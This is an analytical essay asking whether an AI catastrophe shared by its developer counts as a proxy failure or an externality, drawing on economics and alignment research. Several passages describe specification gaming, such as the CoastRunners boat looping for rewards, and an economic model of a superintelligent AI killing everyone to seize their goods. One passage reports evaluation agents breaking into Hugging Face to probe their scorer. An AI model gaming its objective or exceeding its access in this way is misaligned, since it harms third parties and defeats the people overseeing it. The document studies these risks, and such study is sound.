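# Is an AI catastrophe that would also harm its developer a proxy failure or an externality?

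## Two explanations of harm from an omitted cost

An artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe here means human extinction or disempowerment, the lasting loss of human control over the future. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Their median estimate of the chance of such an outcome was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. A catastrophe would harm the developer, the company that built the system, along with everyone else. There are two common explanations for why a developer would still run the risk, and two much smaller cases show the difference between them.

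The owner of a coal plant sells electricity at a profit, and the people who live downwind breathe the smoke. The plant does what its owner wants. The owner knows about the smoke and may even regret it, but keeps burning coal because it is profitable and the smoke harms other people rather than the owner.

Now suppose a trading firm gives its money to an automated program and tells it to maximize the profit shown in each day's report. The program chooses trades that make a little money almost every day but, once every few years, lose more than the firm has. The reports look excellent for eighteen months, until one day's losses bankrupt the firm. Nobody at the firm wanted this, and nobody there would have accepted the trades after examining them properly.

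In both cases someone left a cost out of the calculation, but the coal plant's cost fell on other people, while the trading firm's fell on the firm itself.

### Proxies and externalities

The trading firm is a principal, the party whose goals the work should serve, and the program is its agent, the party that acts for it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, borrow both terms from economics and point out a difference between employees and AI systems. An employee already has goals, and the employer has to find incentives that align those goals with the job. With an AI system, the principal has to supply the goals by working out what it wants, conveying that to the system, and getting the system to turn it into the right actions. Any of these steps can go wrong.

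The firm's trouble began when it gave the program a proxy, a measurable target pursued in place of what the principal really wants. The firm wanted to be rich over many years, which is hard to measure day to day. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats using proxies as ordinary practice, since people often cannot specify or measure the exact goal, and a proxy usually looks sensible at the start. One health-care algorithm, for instance, used patients' recent medical costs to help judge their level of risk. Problems arise when a system can increase the proxy without advancing the goal. In the standard example, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) retells, an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race.

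A target that omits something is worse than a rough measurement, because a system that maximises the target will give up a great deal of the omitted thing for a tiny gain in the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) extends this tendency to a mathematical result about catastrophe.

Proxy failure is harm, by the principal's own standards, that arises because an agent pursues a proxy that leaves out something the principal values. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which uses it a little more narrowly, for cases where pressure makes an imperfect proxy an increasingly poor guide to the goal. For example, when teachers start to teach to the test, scores stop tracking education. The wider sense used here also includes proxies that were bad from the start. Both senses require harm by the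 principal's own standards, so the coal plant is not a proxy failure, however bad the smoke, because its owner wanted profit and got it.

Economists call the smoke an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser and that the chooser does not take into account. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, distinguishes the private cost, which is what the producer pays, from the social cost, which is the total over everyone, including the producer. For a polluter, the social cost also includes the harm to homes near the smokestack, medical bills and lost tourism. A polluter who considers only the private cost will produce too much.

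In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others, so that the private cost equals the social cost. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties might instead settle the matter themselves. For example, a landlord whose building stands in the smoke could pay the plant to burn less. Both would gain if the payment were more than the plant's lost profit but less than the resulting increase in rents. Helbling adds that such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiating costs and no hidden information. Neither remedy has to eliminate the smoke. Korinek and Balwit likewise argue that some harmful side effects of AI are worth accepting, provided that somebody weighs them.

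One explanation of harm is that those who choose the risk have different interests from those who bear it. This might be called the conflict model, and an externality is its standard case. Better engineering at the coal plant would not help the neighbours unless the owner also had a reason to use it.

### When the chooser suffers too

By definition, an externality requires only a gap between private and social cost. Some of the cost must fall on others, but not all of it, so someone can suffer badly from their own choice and still impose an externality.

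The classic illustration is a pasture that many herders share. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* traces it to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on common land were so "puny and stunted". Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made it famous. A herder who adds one more animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin scores as nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that the other animals needed, but all the herders share that loss, so this herder bears only a fraction of −1. The herder therefore adds the animal, every other herder reasons the same way, and the pasture is ruined for them all.

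Suppose there are 100 herders, and an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does damage worth 2, which all the herders share equally. A herder who adds an animal gains 1 and loses 0.02, for a net gain of 0.98, while the herders as a group lose 1. If all 100 add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 2, so each ends up 1 worse off than at the start. But any herder who had held back while the others went ahead would have been worse off by another 0.98.

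In general, suppose a choice brings the chooser a gain *G* and causes a total loss *L*, of which a share *s* falls on the chooser. A self-interested chooser goes ahead whenever *G* > *sL*, but the choice is bad for the group whenever *G* < *L*, assuming that nobody else enjoys any of the gain. The externality therefore causes harm when *sL* < *G* < *L*. At the coal plant, *s* is close to zero and this range is wide. On the pasture, *s* is 1 in 100, which narrows the range slightly. The range disappears only when *s* reaches 1 and the chooser bears the whole loss. Knowing that a chooser would be harmed is therefore little help in predicting the choice without knowing how large that harm is compared with the gain. Hardin describes pollution in much the same way, as a system of "fouling our own nest" in which each polluter's share of the cost of the waste is less than the cost of cleaning it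 up.

People can also harm themselves, without harming anyone else, by ignoring or underweighing a consequence of their own behaviour. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) call this an internality in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*. They describe an earlier experiment in which 17 people had ten minutes to earn as much as they could by pressing either of two keys. Each press earned two cents, with a short wait before the next. The wait after the first key was always two seconds shorter than the wait after the second, but both waits grew longer the more often a person had chosen the first key in the last ten presses. Each person's choices affected only their own earnings. The best plan was to press the second key every time, but nobody did. All but one person favoured the first key, and more than 40 per cent chose it at least nine times in ten, although pressing only that key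 earned 67 per cent of what the best plan would have paid.

Herrnstein and colleagues give two sorts of reason for such lapses. Some people do not notice the consequence, or notice it but cannot work out what to do about it. Others understand the consequence but are drawn to the nearer reward anyway, like a workaholic who can see that the extra hours are harming life at home. In *Sin Taxes*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) add overconfidence and other biased beliefs about oneself. A single act can also produce both an externality and an internality. According to *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, sugary drinks create health system costs that the drinkers do not pay, which is an externality, and harm the drinkers more than they expected, which is an internality.

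An internality resembles a proxy failure in that both leave the chooser worse off by the chooser's own standards. A proxy failure comes from an agent that pursues the wrong target, whereas an internality comes from an error in the chooser's own judgement. At the bankrupt trading firm, the program's trades were a proxy failure, and the managers' trust in eighteen months of good reports was an internality. Likewise, an AI developer may cause an outcome it did not want because it specified the machine badly, because it understood the machine but misjudged the odds, or because it knew the odds and preferred not to think about them.

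### Two relationships

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from conflating two relationships. The first is between the developer and its AI system, and depends on whether the system does what the developer wants. The second is between the developer and the public, and depends on whether what the developer wants is good for the public. Korinek and Balwit call success in the first "direct alignment" and success in the second "social alignment". They use "operator" for whoever creates and controls the system. A proxy failure is a breakdown of the first relationship, and an externality is a breakdown of the second.

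Korinek and Balwit also give two examples in which Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises user engagement on a social network. In the first, he learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and does not change course. In the second, he is dismayed to find the same thing. They class the first as a failure of social alignment and the second as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. The model and the harm are the same in both cases. Only Mark's attitude to the polarisation differs, so studying the code would not show which explanation is right.

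Dismay is a weak test of which explanation applies, though. Suppose Mark is dismayed but leaves the model running because of the advertising revenue. The proxy failure has then become an externality, whatever he feels about it. An owner's actions after learning of the harm are better evidence, provided that changing course would mean giving something up. Extinction would leave no chance to respond, so any evidence has to come from how a developer behaves beforehand.

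Catastrophe is hard to classify because it resembles both cases. The developer's executives, staff and investors would die, or lose control of their future, along with everyone else. In terms of the first relationship, this is like the trading firm's bankruptcy: nobody inside the company wants it, which suggests that the system did not do what its maker intended. In terms of the second, it is like the pasture, because the developer would take much of the gain from success and bear only a small part of humanity's loss from failure. Neither comparison is exact. The people at the developer would lose everything they have, whereas the herder loses only a little grass. They are also gambling with everyone else's future, which the trading firm was not. The dispute is over whether the prospect of losing everything is enough to make a developer as careful as the public would want. That depends in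 part on each side's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still go ahead.

### Three questions that separate the explanations

Three questions help to sort cases. They were made up for this comparison and are not established in economics or AI research. To answer each one, the reader imagines a single change to the situation and considers whether the harm would still occur.

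1. Would the harm still occur if the developer fully understood and controlled its system?
2. Would it still occur if the developer bore everyone's losses?
3. Would it still occur if developers could bind one another?

The two explanations differ in whether better understanding and control would prevent the harm. The trading firm would not have gone bankrupt if it had fully understood and controlled its program. The coal plant's neighbours would keep coughing however well its owner understood and controlled the furnace, and herders may overgraze a pasture even if they know everything about grass. Among internalities, knowledge would help the people at the two keys who had not worked out the pattern, but it would do little for the workaholic.

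The second change makes whoever causes the harm feel all of it, which takes Pigou's tax to its limit. A coal-plant owner who personally felt every medical bill and spoiled afternoon would fit filters, burn less, or stop. Korinek and Balwit use a similar benchmark: if society itself created and ran the AI system, and knew its own preferences, the social problem would shrink to the direct one, the ordinary difficulty of getting a machine to do what its owner wants. At the trading firm, the change makes no obvious difference, since the losses were already its own. But this second question separates the two explanations less clearly than the first, because a firm with more to lose takes more care, and care prevents some honest mistakes. If the firm had also gambled with its clients' savings and had to feel their losses, it might have spent another month checking the program.

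The third question identifies conflicts among the choosers themselves. Herders who can make an enforceable agreement will limit their herds, and all of them will be glad of it, including those who would have cheated without it. Hardin called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". An agreement among coal-plant owners would not help the people downwind in this way, because the owners have no conflict with one another over the smoke. Likewise, a binding agreement among developers would help only if each of them would prefer to hold back if the others did too.

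A catastrophe can be both a proxy failure and an externality. Leigh's lecture treats extinction as "the last externality", with too little spent on prevention because most of the benefit goes to other people. It also describes a machine that optimises a measurable target and harms whatever its designers failed to encode. If a catastrophe requires both a system with the wrong target and a developer willing to release it too soon, then either perfect control of the system or making the developer bear everyone's losses would have prevented it, so each explanation describes a real cause.

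## The case that a catastrophe shared by the developer is a proxy failure

Some people would reject half of that diagnosis. They hold that extinction cannot be an externality in any useful sense, because a developer that caused it would die too. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An externality persists because it is profitable. Somebody comes out ahead from the activity that causes the harm, even after suffering their own share of it.
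2. Human extinction leaves nobody in that position, since the developer's executives, staff and investors die along with everyone else.
3. A developer that fully understood and controlled its system would therefore never let it cause extinction.
4. So if extinction happens, it must come from error or from lack of control.

The conclusion is broader than "proxy failure" because it also covers a developer that misjudges what its system will do to the world. In both cases the developer gets an outcome it did not want, and better knowledge or engineering would help even if its incentives stayed the same.

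In premise 1, "ahead" has to mean better off than one would be after holding back while everyone else carried on. Someone can be ahead in this sense without gaining from the harm itself. The coal plant's owner makes money from burning coal and would be just as happy if the smoke vanished. Someone can also be ahead despite ending up worse off than at the start. All 100 herders on the ruined pasture do, yet each did better by adding an animal than by holding back alone. This definition changes nothing for a single developer, which would still be alive if it had held back, but it might matter with several developers if another of them would have caused the same catastrophe anyway.

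Premise 2 has exceptions too. One party that might gain from the catastrophe is the AI system itself. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post for economists who doubt the danger, starts from a textbook market in which consumers each own some goods and trade them. One consumer is a superintelligent AI that can, before trading opens, kill all the others and take what they own. The model always has an equilibrium in which the AI does this, and no other equilibrium leaves it better off. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a consumer that always prefers more goods cannot do better than to own all of them. Killing takes no resources in the model, and nobody produces anything, so no future output is lost when people die. A reader's comment points out that the AI might do better to keep people alive if they were relatively good at making some things.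 Even if the result is right, it does not make extinction an externality of the usual kind, because the AI is the developer's agent, and an agent that gains by harming its principal is a failure of control.

A few people might not count extinction as a loss. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Someone with that view might consider an AI that replaced humanity a success. Disempowerment is a more common difficulty for the argument. If people lost control of the future but went on living comfortably, an investor who cared more about comfort than control could benefit overall. The argument is therefore strongest when the catastrophe is extinction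 and the developer would count that as a loss.

### Externality or knowledge problem

Matthew Barnett made a short version of this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 June 2024, in a comment on a post by Barnes (2024), *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The post introduced a guide from Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In the condensed guide, Founders Pledge argued that AI companies would earn enormous profits while society bore the costs, and compared them to chemical companies that pollute rivers and large banks whose failure endangers the financial system.

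Barnett disagreed. AI has negative externalities, he wrote, but so does every technology, and an existential risk falls on developers as well as on everyone else. It was therefore unclear to him whether fully rational developers who knew all the relevant facts would have any incentive to race dangerously. He thought the main danger was a "knowledge problem": nobody can easily predict what will happen when AI spreads widely over a long period, so developers may act unwisely because they don't know the full consequences.

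He wanted to distinguish the two diagnoses because they call for different policies. If AI has large negative externalities that its positive ones do not outweigh, the remedy could be a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect. If the problem is ignorance, the remedy looks more like research into how AI will develop and affect the world.

The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A tax works on a developer that knows about a danger to other people and gives it too little weight. It does much less for a developer that would care about the danger but doesn't know of it. That developer might build somewhat less AI of every kind without learning which systems to avoid. Good research would change its plans without compulsion, and might lead it to lobby for rules that also bound its rivals. But research would not deter a developer that already knew the risk and thought it worth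 taking.

The two problems also overlap more than the comment suggests. Research into whether advanced AI is safe helps every developer, including those that paid nothing for it, so each has some reason to let the others fund it. Developers can therefore remain ignorant of the risks partly because of an externality. The guide's comparison with banks is also harder to dismiss than the one with polluted rivers, because a bank's shareholders lose their money when it fails, yet the wider damage to the financial system is still an externality.

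### Why a system gives up whatever its target omits

Barnett's knowledge problem concerns what developers believe about the world. The theory of wrong targets is more exact, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) introduces it with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did. The paper uses the story because Midas got precisely what he asked for and was himself the victim.

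The model contains a human, representing any designer, and a robot, representing any AI system. The human cares about *L* attributes of the world. Utility measures how well things are going by the human's own standards, and it rises whenever any one of these attributes rises. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute requires lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The human can change the world only through the robot, and can tell it about only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*). The robot then keeps increasing a proxy score that depends only on those *J* attributes.

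Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. The numbers below illustrate a simple version in which no attribute can fall below zero, revenue always equals engagement, and diversity always equals well-being.

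| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy score also raises the designer's utility, from 18.8 to 20. After that, the score keeps improving while the designer's utility keeps falling. The last step is the most lopsided, with the score gaining only about 0.14 while diversity and well-being together lose their last 2 points.

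As long as well-being is above its minimum, the robot can raise its score by lowering well-being slightly and spending the freed resources on revenue. It therefore will not settle on a state of the world until well-being is at its minimum. The same reasoning applies to every other omitted attribute, however much the human values it.

A utility of 14.1 is worse than where the designer started, but it is not a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to get a catastrophe. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a very low floor. Then, for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that the robot eventually brings the human's utility to that level or below. This holds for every incomplete proxy.

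They also explain that the first condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, or takes more away from the other attributes. The damage in the table comes from the second effect, since increasing revenue from 3 to 4 uses 7 of the 100 units in the budget, whereas increasing it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

This theorem leads to extinction only if the target leaves out human survival, or something survival depends on, and the system is powerful enough to push what was left out as low as it can go. The model assumes that the robot eventually achieves the best score available, which is a strong assumption about any real system. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* grants that the language models of its time were poorly described as maximising anything, but predicts that companies will build more goal-directed systems because those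 perform better.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal designs the system, chooses the proxy and suffers the entire loss. This matches the argument that extinction must be an error, but it is an assumption of the model rather than a result. The model has only one human, and the paper leaves combining several people's preferences to later work.

Suppose instead that the company in the example cares only about revenue and engagement, while diversity and well-being matter only to its users. The proxy score is then the company's own utility, which rises from 6 to 14.1 without ever falling, while the users lose everything they cared about. The system behaves exactly as before, but the proxy failure has become an externality, as with Mark's recommendation model. A developer presumably does care about its own survival, so extinction looks much more like Midas's proxy failure than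 the coal plant's externality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, each gain in the score would be a real gain, but this is hard to do without a full list of those attributes. The human could also keep watching and revising the target, or switch the robot off. They prove that careful revision brings steady improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and does not interfere with the revising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists a cruder approach that several researchers have discussed, which is to limit how hard the system optimises. In the table, this would mean stopping at the second row.

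A developer that would otherwise bear the loss has good reason to adopt such remedies, whereas the coal plant's owner has little reason to fit filters. In the model, though, the developer loses nothing by delaying. A real developer that moves slowly enough for people to react gives up income, and perhaps its lead, and has to decide whether the extra safety is worth it.

### The genie and the oil company

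In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the Midas argument with a genie who grants three wishes, the third of which is always to undo the first two. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Catastrophe then requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine doesn't have to be malicious or have any goals beyond the ones people gave it.

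Russell does not think a longer list of goals would solve the problem. In the Future of Life Institute conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said that an objective with a thousand terms would probably still omit a million others. He gave the example of the colour of the sky, which nobody lists as a human value because nobody is proposing to change it, though plenty of people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. Russell would rather build machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them, though he admits that this approach has its own difficulties.

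Pinker thought that this underestimated engineers. A car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, and nobody sensible would give an untested system control of the planet's infrastructure. He relied on much the same idea as premise 3, that competent people do not knowingly build something that destroys them, but he concluded, more optimistically, that they would avoid the error. Russell replied that testing can miss faults. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations without finding the fault in its arithmetic circuitry, and it would be far harder to simulate every way a powerful AI might use the world. Tests can also cause trouble themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI had to contain them and later paused some of its own training.

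In that conversation, Russell said he did not find destruction by superintelligent AI particularly plausible, partly because he expected early warnings and, if nobody could find a fix, strong restrictions on further development.

Russell's other well-known example supports the argument less. He suggests, crediting the computer designer Danny Hillis, thinking of the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system with a badly designed objective, something like a discounted stream of quarterly profits. He says in a Financial Times column by John Thornhill, carried by the NZ Herald, that society gave the industry the fixed objective of maximising its profit "and it has won". He describes a corporation as already a kind of superintelligent machine with human parts, which has outwitted everybody else.

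But the fossil fuel industry's owners wanted profit, and they got it. Pinker offered what he called a simpler explanation: people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage they do to others. The coal plant example has the same structure. Russell's description works only if the principal is society as a whole, which allowed companies to pursue returns for their shareholders and left out the climate. If the principal is the shareholders, the objective was not wrong. Russell also said that the industry was ignoring externalities, and Thornhill compared the redesign of AI objectives to a carbon tax.

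Choosing the principal this freely would allow almost any externality to count as a proxy failure. An AI system that killed everyone would count even if the principal were its developer, because the developer, like Midas but unlike the oil companies' owners, would have lost by its own standards.

### Why anyone would build it

If extinction could come only from error, someone has to explain how so many capable people could be so wrong about something that would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone, expect many of their readers to ask how that could happen.

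They begin with a cynical answer from game theory. An engineer who expects OpenAI to destroy the world may also expect Google to do it if OpenAI shuts down. Staying home would barely change the odds, while going to work brings a six- or seven-figure salary and a share of the winnings if everyone survives. They see some truth in this. Elon Musk has said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. But they think that using this to explain most AI companies' behavior is "somewhat overdoing things."

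In their view, people often harm themselves by accident, and enthusiastic inventors are especially prone to it. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. AI executives, they suggest, tend to have some appealing idea that is supposed to make the hard part easy, and have grown used to a level of danger that would horrify other engineers. Some may repeat the arguments that AI could cause extinction without really expecting it to happen to them. Also, those who took the danger most seriously in 2015 did not found AI companies, which left the field to people who had found a way to feel all right about the danger.

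This evidence is informal. Yudkowsky and Soares spoke to many of the founders beforehand, but they offer much of the psychology as a guess, and they have a strong view about whether the founders are mistaken. They do point out that some researchers now say they must build superintelligence before China does, but that people did not give this reason when OpenAI began. That is awkward for the view that rivalry explains everything.

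If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the AI race comes more from bad judgement than from calculation, which supports the argument that extinction would be an error. But that error need not be a proxy failure. Midgley's error, for example, was a false belief about lead and involved no proxy. An AI developer could make both mistakes by giving a system the wrong target and then believing it was safe.

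### An unwanted outcome and an accepted gamble

As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, Midgley also differs from many AI executives in that he insisted his product was safe. The heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that theirs might kill everyone.

This exposes a gap in the step from premise 2 to premise 3. If nobody at the developer wants extinction, nobody there would choose it as a certainty, but they might still accept a gamble in which extinction is one possible result. Similarly, a patient who has an operation on a painful knee accepts a small chance of dying under the anaesthetic. If the patient does die, nobody wanted it, and the immediate cause may well be an error, such as a wrong dose. But the decision to have the operation need not have been an error, because the patient may have known the odds and preferred them to living with the pain.

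Barnett's condition that developers be fully rational and know all the relevant facts could therefore mean two things. If those facts include how the system will turn out, a developer whose system was going to cause extinction would know it and stop, but nobody knows that in advance. If the facts include only the odds, a developer could know them perfectly, reason without a mistake, and still go ahead. Investigation would then help only if it showed the odds to be worse than the developer had thought.

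The public statements that Yudkowsky and Soares collect sound more like this second kind of knowledge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of humanity dying out within a year of AI reaching roughly human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Bridge engineers, by comparison, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

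Yudkowsky and Soares take such numbers as signs of scope neglect, the tendency to feel much the same about a harm whatever its size, and of an engineering culture that has got used to danger. They may be right, and some of the speakers may not fully believe their numbers. But a person can also give such numbers after weighing a terrible outcome against a very attractive one. Russell estimates that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion in today's terms. A developer that captured one ten-thousandth of that would have $1.35 trillion.

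In economics, a principal may also knowingly leave its agent some room to fail. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes alignment as a principal–agent problem that produces "agency costs", which include losses from the agent departing from the principal's goals and the principal's spending on supervision. A sensible employer stops paying for more supervision once it would cost more than it saved, and tolerates the remaining misconduct. An ordinary employee might still pad some expenses, while a sufficiently powerful AI system could still pose some chance of catastrophe, which the developer would reduce if doing so were free but otherwise accepts.

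If the system then failed, it would have done something its developer never wanted, and the failure could fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model exactly. The developer would still have chosen to take the risk. Its own exposure gives it a reason to refuse some gambles, but the risk at which it refuses depends on what it expects to gain and how much of the loss it takes into account. Everyone else would be exposed to the same gamble, and might have wanted to refuse it at a much lower risk.

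## The case that it is still an externality

Suppose only one company in the world can build advanced AI. Its executives know the odds of catastrophe, reason without mistakes, and want to stay alive as much as anyone else does. If they would still take a bigger risk than the public wants, the reason can't be a race with rivals or a misunderstanding.

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people might create AI systems they know could cause human extinction. A person who strongly wants humanity to survive can still take that risk if extinction is only a possibility or is far off, the system would benefit them, and they don't value humanity's survival radically more than their other interests.

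In one of her examples, someone has to choose between deploying the largest model to date and trying to call off the project. They believe models will become an existential threat at some scale, but are very unsure which, and put the chance that this model is that dangerous at 1 per cent. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their career, which would suffer badly if they stopped the project. So they have reason to deploy the model.

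Grace assumes that a person values humanity's future, their own life included, at ten careers, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is an average loss of a tenth of a career. To stop at those odds, a person whose whole career was at stake would have to value that future at about a hundred careers. Some people surely do. Grace supports the figure of ten only loosely, by noting that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people and that many claim not to care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake. But someone could value humanity's future at fifty careers, which is a lot more concern than most people show, and still go ahead.

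Grace calls such a catastrophe an externality. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, so anyone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. That conclusion follows only if the person taking the risk also gets an outsized share of the gain.

### When the developer and the public disagree

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe. Compared with holding back, going ahead brings a person a gain *b* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it doesn't. On average, the person can expect (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*. This is positive whenever *b* is greater than *p*(*b* + *L*), so the person's risk threshold is

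p\* = b / (b + L).

The numbers below are invented. They count the loss of everything as 100 for anybody, whether an executive or a member of the public.

| Person | Gain if all goes well (*b*) | Loss in catastrophe (*L*) | Risk threshold (*p*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Member of the public, small gain | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Member of the public, same gain as the executive | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
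| Member of the public, large gain | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

At a 3 per cent risk, the executive, who stands to gain 5, would go ahead with the project, while a member of the public who stands to gain only 1 would want to stop it, even though a catastrophe would kill them both. If the member of the public also gains 5, the two agree exactly, even if neither cares about the other. If the member of the public gains 10, the executive is more cautious and would turn down a 7 per cent risk that the member of the public would rather take.

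The conflict therefore depends on how people share both the gain and the harm. Suppose the people at the developer receive a fraction *g* of the world's total gain and bear a fraction *s* of its total loss. Their threshold is higher than the world's if *g* is larger than *s*, and lower if *g* is smaller. The herders' formula left this out because it assumed that nobody else shared the gain. Members of the public also disagree a good deal with one another, which the totals don't show. For example, someone who expects to gain nothing from AI has a threshold of zero.

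How large *b* could be depends on what the gain consists of. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) describes a technology that would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, that person should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the figure drops to 2 per cent or less, because people who already live well gain more from extra years of life than from extra consumption.

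But rapid growth might also bring cures for cancer and heart disease. Jones finds that if AI halved death rates, even someone for whom extra money quickly matters less as they get richer would accept about a 25 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe. This is because a selfish person cares about their total chance of dying, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

An AI executive who is already rich may therefore gain little from another billion dollars, while a patient with an incurable disease could gain a great deal from a cure. If most of AI's benefit came from such cures, the public's threshold could be as high as the executive's, or higher. But the executive might also want to be the person who built the AI, and Jones's calculation doesn't include that motive.

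### The public's share of the gain

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that a developer who destroys the world dies too, but says this is orders of magnitude less bad for the developer than for the world. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he imagines a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He calls this a good bet for the company but a bad one for society as a whole.

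His example works if the company's profit is the only benefit. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The company's expected profit is $50 billion, so the world loses $30 billion on average.

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create, however. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated their share for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He inferred from how much profits rose with productivity that innovators at first captured about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation. He assumed that they then lost about a fifth of that advantage each year as patents expired and others copied them. Over the whole life of an innovation, they captured about 2.2 per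 cent of its value to society, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

If Weil's $100 billion were 2.2 per cent of the technology's value to everyone, that value would be about $4.5 trillion. A 50 per cent chance of gaining it would be worth $2.3 trillion, nearly thirty times the expected loss of $80 billion. The bet would then be good for the world as well, until the risk of extinction reached about 1 in 35,000.

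That is a fair reply to Weil's example, but it does not make the developer's threshold the same as the public's. Suppose that 1,000 people own and run the company and split the profits equally, so that each can expect $50 million. A 1 per cent chance of death costs each of them $100,000 at the regulators' rate. Even someone who valued their life at $1 billion would count that risk as a loss of only $10 million. These people could therefore accept a 1 per cent risk, which is 350 times the highest risk that the world as a whole would accept. The gap arises because their share of the gain, a fiftieth, is far larger than their share of the deaths, one eight-millionth.

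This comparison is rough. The $10 million figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, and nobody would sell their life for it. Extra money is also worth less to people who are already rich, as Jones points out, and in reality many outside investors would share the profits. All of this narrows the gap, but the gap is very large.

Nordhaus's figure may also be too low for AI. It averages over a whole economy and half a century, and it counts only profits above a normal return on investment. He notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of a new medicine, while farming has become much more productive without becoming especially profitable. He doubted that the internet companies of the 1990s could keep much of the value they created, because information is so easy to copy. A sole developer of advanced AI would have no imitators, and might keep far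 more than 2.2 per cent.

### What a selfish public would spend

The threshold formula treats the risk as fixed, but a developer can spend money to reduce it. In a paper with the same title as his talk, Jones asks how much people who care only about themselves should be willing to spend on reducing the risk.

In his model, one "representative" person stands for everybody and divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction about ten years from now. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent. Spending could at most halve it, and spending an entire year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The person's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.

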